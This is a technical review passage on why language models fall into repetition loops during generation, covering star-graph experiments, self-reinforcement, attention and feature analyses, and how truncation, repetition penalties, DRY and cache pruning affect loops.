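Copying from earlier text helps a model with most documents, so the ability to copy does not explain why a model gets stuck at one point in an answer and not at another. An explanation has to cover both what produces the first repeats and what keeps them going. Researchers have studied how loops start mostly in small models trained on an artificial task, but they have directly measured the continuation in language models.

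### When going back is the likeliest step

While reasoning, a model can often either take the next step or go back, for example to restate a fact or check an earlier result. Going back is easy to learn because the text to repeat is already there. The next step can be much harder to learn because it depends on the details of the problem. Pipis and colleagues prove what a model learns if it cannot tell which of several next steps is right.

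Suppose that n kinds of situation occur equally often in the training text, and each has its own correct next step. In every situation, the text takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and goes back with probability p. A model that can't tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them. If it gives probability q₀ to going back and qᵢ to next step i, its average training loss is

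loss = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × Σ log qᵢ

The loss is lowest when the model matches the overall frequencies:

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

The model learns the correct probability p of going back, which is the same everywhere, but splits the probability of going forward evenly among n candidates. Greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, so it goes back whenever p is larger than (1 − p)/n. The table uses p = 0.3.

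| Next steps the model cannot tell apart | Probability of each | Probability of going back | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | forward |
| 2 | 35% | 30% | forward |
| 3 | 23.3% | 30% | back |
| 5 | 14% | 30% | back |
| 10 | 7% | 30% | back |

With five candidates, the steps forward have a combined probability of 70%, but going back, at 30%, is more likely than any single one of them. If going back leads to the same choice with the same probabilities, greedy decoding goes back again and the model loops. With two candidates, it goes forward, though it picks the wrong step half the time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would rarely get stuck in either case, because the chance of going back ten times in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000.

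The formula may also explain why many instruction-tuned models loop less than reasoning models. The text used to train these instruction-tuned models seldom goes back to an earlier step, so p is small. At p = 0.02, greedy decoding would go back only if the model confused more than 49 possible next steps with one another.

This result does not directly apply to real text, because Pipis and colleagues treat a step as a chunk of several tokens, while greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all five candidate steps began with "So", that word would have a probability of 70% and the model would write it. For the model to go back, the candidates must begin with different tokens, or the model must turn back partway through a sentence.

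### The star-graph experiment

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues built a task in which every step is a single token. A start point leads to a hub, and five paths of four steps each lead from the hub to different endpoints. The model receives the start, one endpoint as the goal, and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write a route from the start to the goal. The points' labels change at random from problem to problem, so the model cannot memorize routes.

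The training routes imitate reasoning that sometimes starts over. At each point, they move toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy because it only requires copying the start's label. Most forward steps are also easy because each point along a path has only one connection leading onward. The hub has five, and choosing the right one requires working out which path ends at the goal. Transformers trained to predict the next token tend to learn the later steps quickly but never learn to make this choice.

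Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on 2 million routes. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5.48% of new problems, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. It often alternated between the start and the hub, and many routes hit the token limit before reaching the goal. Raising the temperature greatly reduced the looping but increased accuracy only to about 20%. The training routes never left the correct path, so the model learned to follow the same path again after each restart, even if it was wrong.

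In another version, the training routes sometimes included wrong turns at the hub. The next step led to the correct path with probability 0.5, to one of the other four with a combined probability of 0.2, and to the start with probability 0.3. Greedy accuracy was still near zero. At a temperature of 1, random choices got the model out of the loop, and accuracy reached 72.25%. The model still had not learned which path was correct, and its responses averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

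When Pipis and colleagues shortened the paths to two steps, which makes the right choice at the hub easier to learn, the model solved nearly every problem and hardly ever looped. They controlled both the graph and the training data, so this is causal evidence that a hard choice combined with an easy way back can produce loops. The evidence applies directly only to small transformers on this task.

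### Why capacity helps and harder problems undo the gain

The same task shows what happens when a model is too small. Pipis and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the two-step paths, using more labels to make the task harder. The last column gives the average probability of jumping back from the hub, with each route counted equally.

| Layers | Parameters | Jumps from hub to start per greedy route | Probability of jumping back |
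|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 million | 53.0 | 53% |
| 2 | 14.2 million | 10.4 | 36% |
| 12 | 85 million | 0 | 29% |

A larger model can tell more situations apart, which lowers n in the formula. This explains only part of the difference between sizes, because the proposition predicts a 30% chance of jumping back at every size, and the two smaller models exceeded it. Pipis and colleagues suggest that neural networks learn common, simple actions first and so overestimate them when they have too little capacity. A large model shows the same bias early in training. After 1% of its training on the four-step paths, the 12-layer model assigned jumping back an average probability of 37% or 43%, depending on whether the training routes included wrong turns.

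A harder problem can cancel the benefit of a larger model by raising n again. At p = 0.3, a larger model that narrows five candidates down to two stops looping. If a harder problem has twelve plausible next steps and the model can narrow them only to five, the model loops again. The 12-layer model never looped under greedy decoding when the paths were two steps long, but it looped heavily when they were four steps long.

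Adding parameters may not help with the four-step paths. According to Pipis and colleagues, the 12-layer model has enough capacity to represent the solution but does not learn it in training. If so, a larger model would loop less only where the smaller one lacked capacity, and some difficulties would remain for models of any size trained in the same way. This could explain why every model would have problems hard enough to make it loop, as they conjecture.

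### Making the same mistake again

Pipis and colleagues found that loops can also start when the model has no hard choice to make. In another version of the task, each training route follows one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end. If that path is wrong, the route returns to the start and a path is chosen at random again. The model doesn't have to work out which path is right and only needs to give each one a probability of 20% at the hub.

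The trained model came close, with typical errors of perhaps 5 percentage points, but its top choice stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits. The most-visited path on each route averaged nearly 12 visits, and the model reached the goal in only 44% of problems. If its errors had changed from one visit to the next, greedy decoding would have tried different paths and soon found the goal.

One possible reason is that having just written a path makes the model more likely to choose it again. This doesn't easily explain why the model's second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, since greedy decoding never selects the second choice. Pipis and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to repeat their errors when a similar decision comes up.

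Randomness helps much more here than with the hard choice at the hub. Accuracy was about 99% at the tested temperatures above zero. At a temperature of 1, the model's routes averaged 29.6 tokens, close to the 30 expected from five attempts of six points each.

Under greedy decoding, even a perfect model could loop forever in this task. If five options are exactly equal and the program always breaks ties in the same order, it will choose the same path every time. Pipis and colleagues changed the training routes by lowering the probability of every path already tried by 10 percentage points and sharing the difference among the others. The retrained model reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never tried a path twice.

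A last variant combines both problems and can make a failed path the most likely next choice. The training routes choose among ten paths, taking the correct one 50% of the time, four of the wrong ones 12.5% of the time each, and the other five never. A model that can't distinguish the paths gives each about 10%. After it tries a wrong path and returns, it can recognize that path from the route so far. Training routes that have tried a wrong path once choose it again 12.5% of the time, so the model should give this one 12.5%. The other nine share the remaining 87.5%, or about 9.7% each, so greedy decoding picks the path that just failed. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the heavy looping they observed, with an average of 17 visits to the most-visited path.

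### How well the graphs match real reasoning

Pipis and colleagues looked for the same patterns in two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops, one on the problem about pairing letters and the other on the problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. They cut off each response at a chosen point and had both the model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each continuation made progress.

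| Where the continuation began | Student made progress | Teacher made progress |
|---|---|---|
| Letter problem, as the final loop begins | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Digit problem, at the first contradiction | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Digit problem, in the final loop | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

The first row fits the account of a hard step next to an easy one. The student kept restating how to sort two letters, while the teacher often found the facts needed to solve the problem. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. The second row resembles a repeated mistake. With greedy decoding, the student derived the same contradiction two or three more times before correcting the error, while the teacher did so immediately.

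This evidence is observational and comes from two problems and one pair of models. Pipis and colleagues did not measure the probability of every possible next step, which would be difficult because the same step can be worded in many ways. They acknowledge that several causes probably act at once in a real model. The comparison shows that a better model gives more probability to steps that make progress, but it doesn't establish that the two mechanisms from the graphs caused these loops.

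Pipis and colleagues also had to correct the graph experiments. Short training sequences are padded to a standard length with meaningless tokens, and a coding mistake had left this padding visible to the models during training. After retraining the affected models, they found that their main conclusions held, but the results changed for how much models overestimate the chance of going back and for how strongly loops build up in the task with equally likely paths. Sources that cite the first version may therefore give different figures. The error did not affect the tests of existing language models.

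In the digit problem's final loop, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations fell into the student's loop, although the teacher had solved the problem when it took over earlier. The teacher may have learning errors of its own, but the text it had to continue was already full of repetition, which could be enough to make a model loop when it would otherwise have made progress.

### Each copy makes the next one more likely

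Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, tested the effect of repeated text directly. They took a sentence, wrote it out up to 100 times in a row and measured the probability that a model gave to each token of each copy. After "I love", for example, "oranges" may be an unlikely word. After "I love oranges. I love", it is much more likely. Their model had 750 million parameters and had learned from Wikipedia articles. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and calculated three scores for every copy:

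- The average token probability shows how likely the copy is overall.
- The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens that are more likely than they were in the original sentence.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that are both more likely than in the original and the model's top choice. If it reached 100%, greedy decoding would reproduce the whole sentence.

A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, even in the random strings. All three scores kept rising with further copies, then leveled off. Xu and colleagues changed only the number of copies in the input, so their evidence for this self-reinforcement is causal. The size of the effect also counts against Fu and colleagues' assumption that context changes the probabilities only through small random errors.

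The effect was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. Sentences from Wikipedia and books reached high probabilities after a few copies, while random strings took longer. Greedy decoding is therefore especially prone to loops, because it builds sentences from the most probable tokens. Sampling produces less probable sentences, and each random draw could end the repetition.

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before, so the model had few examples of this to learn from. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut that works for shorter passages and applies it to whole sentences. For example, a name that has followed certain words once will often follow them again.

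Confidence also grows in real loops. Pipis and colleagues found that, in both OpenThinker3-1.5B responses, the probability of the top token rose toward 1 after the final loop began. Small differences in probability near 1 matter a great deal when a model samples its tokens. The next table assumes a ten-token sentence whose tokens all have the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Probability of another full copy | Average number of further copies |
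|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 9.5 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 99 |

If a model assigns each repeated token a probability of 90%, sampling would usually break the loop within a sentence or two, but at 99.9% it would typically take about a hundred copies of the sentence. Sampling is therefore most likely to break the loop early, before these probabilities have risen.

As a loop continues, the probability of the repeated text may rise more sharply in larger models. Mahaut and Franzon found this pattern when they compared Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, though they ran the largest at reduced numerical precision, which could have affected the result. If the pattern is general, larger models are less likely to enter a loop but also less likely to get out of one once it starts.

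### A few loops in the training data are enough

Pipis and colleagues used their graph task to test how much looping text a model must be trained on before its confidence builds up during a loop. In the version with a hard choice at the hub, they replaced 0.1% of the training examples with routes that only circled between the start and the hub. In the resulting model, the probability of jumping back rose toward 1 as a loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed near 30%, the rate in the ordinary routes, or drifted downward.

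So few examples can have this effect because each completed circle is strong evidence that the route is a looping one. On an ordinary route, the chance of moving from the start to the hub and jumping straight back is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. On a looping route it is 100%, so each completed circle multiplies the odds of a looping route by almost five. The table shows what a perfect predictor of this training data would infer when a route reaches the hub.

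| Circles completed | Chance that this is a looping route | Probability of jumping back again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 13% | 39% |
| 4 | 42% | 60% |
| 5 | 78% | 84% |
| 6 | 94% | 96% |

The looping examples hardly affect predictions at the beginning of a route but dominate them after five or six circles. On this account, a model must grow more confident in a loop to predict the training data accurately, so a better predictor would do so too. Some text on web pages repeats many times, and Pipis and colleagues suggest that language models learn the same behavior from it. Training two language models, one with documents that contain long loops and one without, would test this conjecture.

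The added examples made loops much worse. At a temperature of 0.2, with training routes that took no wrong turns, the average number of jumps from hub to start rose from 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%.

The effect was weaker in the version with five equally likely paths, where Pipis and colleagues had to use loops for 1% of the training examples. Under greedy decoding, the average probability of the most-visited path then rose from 21% on the first visit to 80% on the tenth. At a temperature of 0.2, looping increased only slightly, because random choices usually broke the pattern before the path's probability could build up. When the training routes tended to avoid paths already tried, the added loops had no effect, because the model never began to repeat itself. Self-reinforcement strengthens an existing loop, but in these experiments something else had to start it.

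### What changes inside the model

Duan and colleagues examined the internal activity of looping models, mainly a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When a loop began, the entropy of the next-token probabilities fell sharply toward zero, meaning almost all the probability went to one token. This matches the rising confidence that Pipis and colleagues found.

They also compared the model's internal state at the same word in successive cycles. A state is a long list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. As the loop went on, the similarity rose to nearly 1.0 and the distance between the states fell to almost zero. Simple classifiers could tell looping states from normal ones with at least 99% accuracy.

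These findings describe a loop well but don't show what causes it. A model that reads the same word after many identical sentences receives nearly the same input each time, so its states should be nearly identical. The falling entropy could also result from the repetition.

What happens before the exact repetition starts is more informative. Duan and colleagues had found the model cycling through the same ideas in different wording before it repeated a sentence exactly. To see whether this gives a usable warning, they scored the model's state at each sentence with one of their classifiers and added up the scores:

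Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here xᵢ is the score of sentence i, and r is the average score in normal reasoning. The score is higher when the state resembles a loop. A run of high-scoring sentences pushes the total up, but the effect of a single one soon disappears. The program raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

Across eight reasoning models, the method caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops before they began. It raised the alarm 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead on average, so the change in the model's state precedes the exact repetition. But between 24% and 34% of normal responses also set off the alarm. In ordinary use, where perhaps 1% of responses loop, fewer than one alarm in 30 would be correct.

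Duan and colleagues also looked for what triggers each type of loop. Before statement loops, the model often wrote that it could not solve the problem and then tried again. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually common just before a loop, and the model's attention to their earlier uses was unusually high. They conclude that this attention drives the loop, but it could also be a symptom, since a model stuck on a problem will write "Wait" more often. Digit loops seem to begin when a calculation correctly produces a long run of recurring digits that fills the recent text.

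One explanation for why loops continue is a V-shaped pattern of attention. The model attends mostly to the first few tokens of the text, which attract attention whatever they contain, and to roughly the last 128 tokens. Once those recent tokens are all repetition, the model bases its next prediction largely on the loop. This explanation is plausible for short cycles. But if a cycle is longer than 128 tokens, the recent text contains no earlier copy of the next word, so the model must also attend to earlier text.

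Duan and colleagues observed these attention patterns without altering them, so this evidence is correlational too. Li and colleagues came closer to a causal test with repetition dropout, which reduced repetition by hiding repeated pairs of words during training.

### Circuits that copy

Induction heads can look back further than 128 tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces their copying to pairs of attention heads working together across layers. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023), researchers gave GPT-2 Small a 65-word passage three times in a row. Several heads, from the sixth of its twelve layers onward, attended to the matching place in the earlier copies. The researchers conclude that people and language models use substantially different kinds of memory to predict repeated text.

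*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarizes a theory called induction head toxicity. The theory holds that loops occur when induction heads, which copy earlier text, contribute so much to the output that they outweigh other heads that may support a different continuation, and entropy collapses. This would explain self-reinforcement if induction heads respond more strongly when the text contains more copies.

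Induction heads don't seem to account for all the activity linked to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared, in three models, the locations of induction heads with those of neurons that become active when text repeats. The two were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but their locations did not match closely in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. Even sharing a layer is only weak evidence of a connection. Lazaridis and colleagues edited neurons to stop loops and found that knowing which layers had the most activity that seemed linked to loops was not enough to tell where an edit would work.

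### Features that produce repetition

Yao and colleagues intervened in the network directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into a sum of many separate patterns, called features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to something recognizable, such as names or dates. Adding a multiple of a feature to the model's activity strengthens it:

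new activity = old activity + λ × feature direction

In one study, researchers first looked for the layers that contribute most to repetition. They used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" rather than "Jackson". They then strengthened the features in those layers one at a time while the model answered questions. They called a feature a repetition feature if the answers scored at least 0.4 on their repetition measure. The repetition features they found with more than one set of questions mostly concerned names, times and mathematics.

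The table shows repetition scores after strengthening all the repetition features in a layer, strengthening the same number of other features, or switching the repetition features off.

| Model and layer | Questions | Unchanged | Other features strengthened | Repetition features strengthened | Repetition features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | lists | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
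| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | simple facts | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | lists | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | simple facts | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | lists | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | simple facts | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

These results are causal, but the rise after strengthening the features is weak evidence on its own, because Yao and colleagues had selected them for causing repetition when strengthened, and the comparison features had failed the same test. Switching the features off gives better evidence because it played no part in the selection. Doing so lowered scores for lists by between 28% and 49%, so the features contribute to repetition that occurs without any intervention. On simple questions the scores hardly changed, probably because most of the repeated words there were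 ordinary ones.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the larger models resist repetition features better. The scores for simple questions support this, rising by 0.37 in GPT-2 Small and 0.24 in Llama-3.1-8B. On lists, however, the scores rose by 0.35 in GPT-2 Small and 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, so the comparison gives little indication of how today's leading models would respond.

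### More than one mechanism

Loops that arise from ordinary text and loops requested in a prompt involve partly different attention heads. Mahaut and Franzon found that loops from ordinary text appeared early in training, while the heads behind requested loops specialized gradually. In loops from ordinary text, the model attended heavily to tokens that carry little information. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model falls back on repetition when it cannot find anything relevant in the text.

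They also found that the two kinds of loop responded differently to nucleus sampling. Both kinds usually continued when the input already contained several copies. Loops from copying prompts kept nearly the same wording as under greedy decoding, but those from ordinary text often settled on different wording. For example, greedy decoding turned a prompt about downloading a *Justice League* film into a loop about downloading *Mortal Kombat*. With light sampling, the model began repeating the *Justice League* title instead. If a single copying mechanism produced both kinds, they should have responded the same way.

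The distinction is less clear in the smallest model (70 million parameters), which relied on the same two heads in both cases. Most of the evidence about heads is correlational because it comes from measuring their activity.

The two kinds of loop may become more alike as they continue. After several cycles, the model's confidence was high in both cases, and the activity of its attention heads had fallen or leveled off. Mahaut and Franzon think the model may rely more on the nearby text as repetition fills it. A loop could then begin because the model has no good next step and continue because the model is copying. In that case, disabling the copying heads would shorten loops without preventing the first repeats.

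## What sampling, penalties and retraining change

Developers can change the decoding rule, penalize repeated tokens or alter the model itself instead of training a larger one. Each method lowers at least one measure of repetition, but many make the model worse at something else, and some stop the repetition without getting the model to finish its answer.

### Why larger models still need truncation

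If larger models had much more accurate probabilities, they should need less truncated sampling. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested this by comparing two averages. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is while it writes its own text. Log loss, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how poorly it predicts human text. A model is calibrated if the two are equal:

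average of −log P(next token) in the model's own text = average of −log P(next token) in human text

Suppose a model has a log loss of 3.0, which is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. If its entropy is 3.5 (about 33 tokens), its writing is more erratic than human text and tends to become incoherent. If its entropy is 2.0 (about 7 tokens), its writing tends to become repetitive.

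Cao and colleagues measured log loss on human text and entropy during generation in base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens, using sampling without truncation. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from start to finish, but the models' entropy rose as they wrote, because each odd token became part of the input for the next.

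Larger models had nearly the same problem. The gap between entropy and log loss shrank as a power of model size, with an exponent of around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. The table shows what such exponents imply.

| Exponent | Error left after a tenfold increase in scale | Increase needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 89% | 10²⁰ times |
| −0.10 | 79% | 10¹⁰ times |
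| −0.30 | 50% | about 2,150 times |

Cao and colleagues express the middle figure in terms of training data, assuming that data and parameters grow together. Newer model families did somewhat better than average, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code.

The researchers explain the slow progress with a simple model of rare words. Suppose a language model derails whenever it produces a word that it saw only once in training. More training data makes the old rare words familiar but also brings in new ones. If the word ranked i in frequency occurs in proportion to 1/i^α, the chance of producing a word seen only once falls with the number of training tokens m as

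m^(1/α − 1)

For prose, α is close to 1, so the predicted exponent is close to 0 and extra data hardly helps. For code, α is about 1.5 and the predicted exponent is −0.33. The measured exponents are close to these predictions, though three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

The temperature that corrected the entropy was similar for models of different sizes, which explains why developers still use about as much truncation on large models as on small ones. But lowering the temperature also raised log loss, so the adjusted model gave less probability to some human-written text.

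Instruction tuning lowered entropy so far that the largest tuned models had too little, which is associated with repetition. In at least one model family, however, larger models lost no more entropy than smaller ones.

Cao and colleagues' results explain why truncation is still necessary, but they don't show how often large models loop, because the study did not count loops. Its averages could also hide loops, because a few looping responses, with entropy close to zero, would barely lower the average entropy of a model that is otherwise too erratic.

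They also prove that a model could be calibrated without this loss of variety by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be after it. This isn't practical because it would need a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

### Models with fixed sampling settings

Like Opus 4.7, several newer Claude models restrict their sampling settings. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, the only temperature a user can set is 1.0 and the only top-p is 0.99, though both can be left out, and the model does not support top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page gives the same temperature limit for Fable 5, which launched in June 2026. LiteLLM, which connects software to many companies' models, reports that Fable 5.1 returns an error for any other temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Sonnet 5 has no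 sampling parameters.

A temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.99 is close to unrestricted sampling, which would make a base model's text drift. These settings probably work for these models because later training has lowered their entropy. Without greedy decoding, outsiders can't directly compare these models with older ones on many published repetition scores.

### How truncation locks a loop

Truncation keeps a model from drifting, but it can also stop the model from leaving a loop. If the token that continues a loop has a probability of 92%, free sampling has an 8% chance of leaving the loop at that point. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 has no chance of leaving, because the loop token alone exceeds 90% and all other tokens are discarded.

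Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call this a lock. They prove that nucleus sampling with p above 0.5 locks a position exactly when the loop token's probability reaches p. Lowering the temperature first reduces the probability needed. At a temperature of 0.7, the threshold for p = 0.9 falls from 90% to about 82%. Once every position in the repeated passage has locked, the model can't leave the loop.

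To see how often this happens, Chen and Wang repeated sentences, lines of dialogue and pieces of code up to 200 times in the input of eleven open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, stayed locked through the last ten repetitions, compared with none under free sampling.

Even without a lock, a loop can run to the output limit if the chance of leaving it is small enough. In another test, two models answered prompts for structured text such as tables, logs and lists, with output limited to 3,000 tokens. The table gives the number of responses out of 360 that looped until they reached the limit.

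| Sampling | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6, truncated | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, not truncated | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, not truncated | 24 | 0 |

Raising the temperature helped more than removing truncation, but it made Llama's answers less complete. Llama's responses contained an average of 66.1% of the requested items with its default settings, but only 46.7% with free sampling at a temperature of 1. Qwen's average rose from 34.0% to 40.1%, perhaps because loops had ruined so many of its default answers.

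### The standard repetition penalty

A repetition penalty leaves the sampling rule alone and changes the scores behind the probabilities. A model first gives every token a score, and a formula then converts the scores into probabilities in proportion to e^score. The standard penalty divides the score of any token that has already appeared by a number θ, typically between 1 and 1.3:

new score = old score / θ

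The penalty's effect depends on more than the probabilities. The next table shows a choice, at a temperature of 1, between one token that has already appeared and one that hasn't.

| Scores (used token, unused token) | Chance of the used token, no penalty | Chance with θ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5 | 73.1% | 40.5% |
| 16, 15 | 73.1% | 6.3% |

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the original probabilities unchanged but makes the penalty far more severe. Programs also multiply negative scores by θ instead of dividing them, since division would make those tokens more likely. As Chen and Wang point out, the penalty therefore depends on where zero falls among a model's scores, which has no effect on the unpenalized probabilities. A setting that is mild in one model can be destructive in another.

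The standard penalty also doesn't grow as a loop continues, so a token that has appeared a thousand times gets the same penalty as one that has appeared once. Meanwhile, the probability of each token in the loop approaches 1. A penalty that subtracts at most 3 from a token's score only raises the probability at which top-p sampling with p = 0.9 locks into a loop from 90% to 99.45%, and many loops exceed that.

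In the tests on repeated passages, 77% to 100% of passages stayed locked in ten of the eleven models under a presence penalty. This penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token already used. A frequency penalty subtracts more each time a token appears. When it counted only the last 64 tokens, 56% to 99% of passages in those ten models stayed locked. When it counted the whole text, none stayed locked to the end, but this version also penalizes every comma and "the". In the structured-text test, even a weak whole-text penalty cut the share of requested items in Llama's answers from 66.1% to 43.3%.

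Lazaridis and colleagues measured how the penalty damages code by asking Gemma 4 E4B, one of the two smaller models in their study, for a long Rust program 30 times at each of three penalty settings (θ). At θ = 1.00 and 1.15, all 30 attempts produced normal code, although one at 1.15 reached the 4,096-token limit. At 1.30, 22 attempts reached the limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented commands or other broken code. The penalty also damaged refusals, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

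The 31-billion-parameter version completed all 30 programs at a penalty of 1.30. A larger model may score the correct token so far above the alternatives that the penalty doesn't change which one is chosen, but testing one prompt isn't enough to tell whether this holds for other code.

### Choosing a penalty with RAP

Ordinary accuracy scores are a poor guide to setting the penalty because they often ignore repetition. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, propose a score that combines the two. Their program looks for runs of at least five spaces or punctuation marks, and for strings of at least five characters that repeat immediately. It adds up the length of the extra copies and divides by the length of the text to get the repetition ratio, RR. The score is

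RAP = performance × (1 − RR)³

In one example, a model correctly answers a question about Panama's currency, then repeats "United States Dollar" and ends with a row of dots. The answer's accuracy is 100%, but 37.3% of the text is repetition, so its RAP is 0.627³, or about 25%.

Huang and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on question answering and translation, using a temperature of 0. On one set of questions, Phi-3-mini was most accurate with no penalty, but 6.07% of its text was repetition. Choosing the penalty by RAP instead gave a value of 1.1, which removed 98.8% of the repetition and lowered the accuracy score by 1.1%. For Llama-3-8B, choosing the penalty by RAP cut repetition by 93.1% on one set of questions and 73.9% on another, and lowered performance by 3.7% on both.

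RAP is useful for choosing a setting, but it can mislead when used to rank models. A model that is always right but has an RR of 20.6% gets the same score as one that is right half the time and never repeats itself. The cube is also a matter of preference. The researchers chose it because it gave the largest reduction in repetition minus loss of performance, with a point of each counted equally.

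The score also pools all responses before calculating RR, which gives long loops great weight. Only 3.8% of Gemma-1.1-7B's responses to one set of questions contained repetition, but the repeated text made up 91.53% of its total output, so RAP would multiply its accuracy by 0.0006.

### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalizes repeated sequences instead of repeated words. Before each step, it checks whether the latest tokens match an earlier passage, then penalizes the token that would extend the match. If M is the length of the match, it subtracts this amount from the token's score:

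penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2), for matches of two or more tokens

Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat on the". The last five words match the first five, so choosing "mat" would extend the copy. If "mat" had a 95% probability, the penalty of 4.29 would lower it to about 21%. The table shows how quickly the effect grows.

| Length of the match | Penalty | Probability of a token that started at 95% |
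|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0 | 95% |
| 2 tokens | 0.80 | 89.5% |
| 3 tokens | 1.40 | 82.4% |
| 5 tokens | 4.29 | 20.7% |
| 8 tokens | 22.98 | nearly 0% |

In ordinary prose, the penalty grows with the length of the match and soon outweighs the high probability the model assigns to continuing the loop. But to protect formatting, DRY stops counting a match at a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and never penalizes those characters. If a loop has at most six tokens between such marks, a match can't exceed five tokens and the penalty can't exceed 4.29, however long the loop runs. Loops of short lines or data records therefore often continue despite the penalty.

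Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons into sentences at regular intervals. With a colon after every four tokens, 94% of the passages that had locked without DRY stayed locked with it. With six tokens between colons, 61% stayed locked, and with eight, 0.2% did. When they inserted semicolons, which DRY ignores, no passage stayed locked. In ordinary generation by six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had seven or fewer tokens between marks.

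The proposed remedy counts copies as well as measuring their length. If the last 24 tokens have occurred before, the program counts how many times each candidate token followed them. The penalty starts once a candidate has followed them twice and triples with each further occurrence, regardless of punctuation. The next table totals the results for five models on the structured-text prompts, with 1,800 responses per row.

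| Method | Responses with a loop | Loops that ran to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default sampling | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY with the count penalty | 34 | 0 |
| Count penalty alone | 92 | 1 |

DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations legitimately reuse expressions. When Chen and Wang asked models to repeat a sentence several times or a chorus after each verse, DRY cut the success rate from above 90% to about 10%.

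The count penalty alone kept the default accuracy in mathematics and recovered about half of the lost copying ability in a stricter test, but it produced fewer of the requested list items than DRY in four of the five models. It is therefore the better choice for reasoning, while DRY with the count penalty suits long lists. Neither stops a model from restating the same thought in new words.

With the same prompts and default sampling, Qwen3.6-35B looped in 4.5% of its responses and the smaller Qwen3-4B in 15.6%. DRY reduced the larger model's looping responses from nine to four out of 200, and those four also had short gaps between marks. The two models belong to different generations, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

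### Removing a loop from the cache

LoopGuard, by Xu and colleagues, leaves the probabilities alone and removes the repeated text from what the model can attend to. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a cache so that it need not recompute them. LoopGuard watches the last 256 tokens for three signs of a loop:

- fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct
- the text compresses to less than 12% of its size
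- the top token's probability has stayed above 90% for at least six steps

When at least two are present and the repetition persists, it rebuilds the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the older text and some recent tokens, but drops the repeated passage. The model then continues from the shortened cache.

On prompts designed to cause loops, the loop rate for two small models fell from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%, and average response length fell from nearly the full 2,500 tokens to about 1,400. The timing mattered, because pruning the cache throughout the response still left a loop rate of 79.8%.

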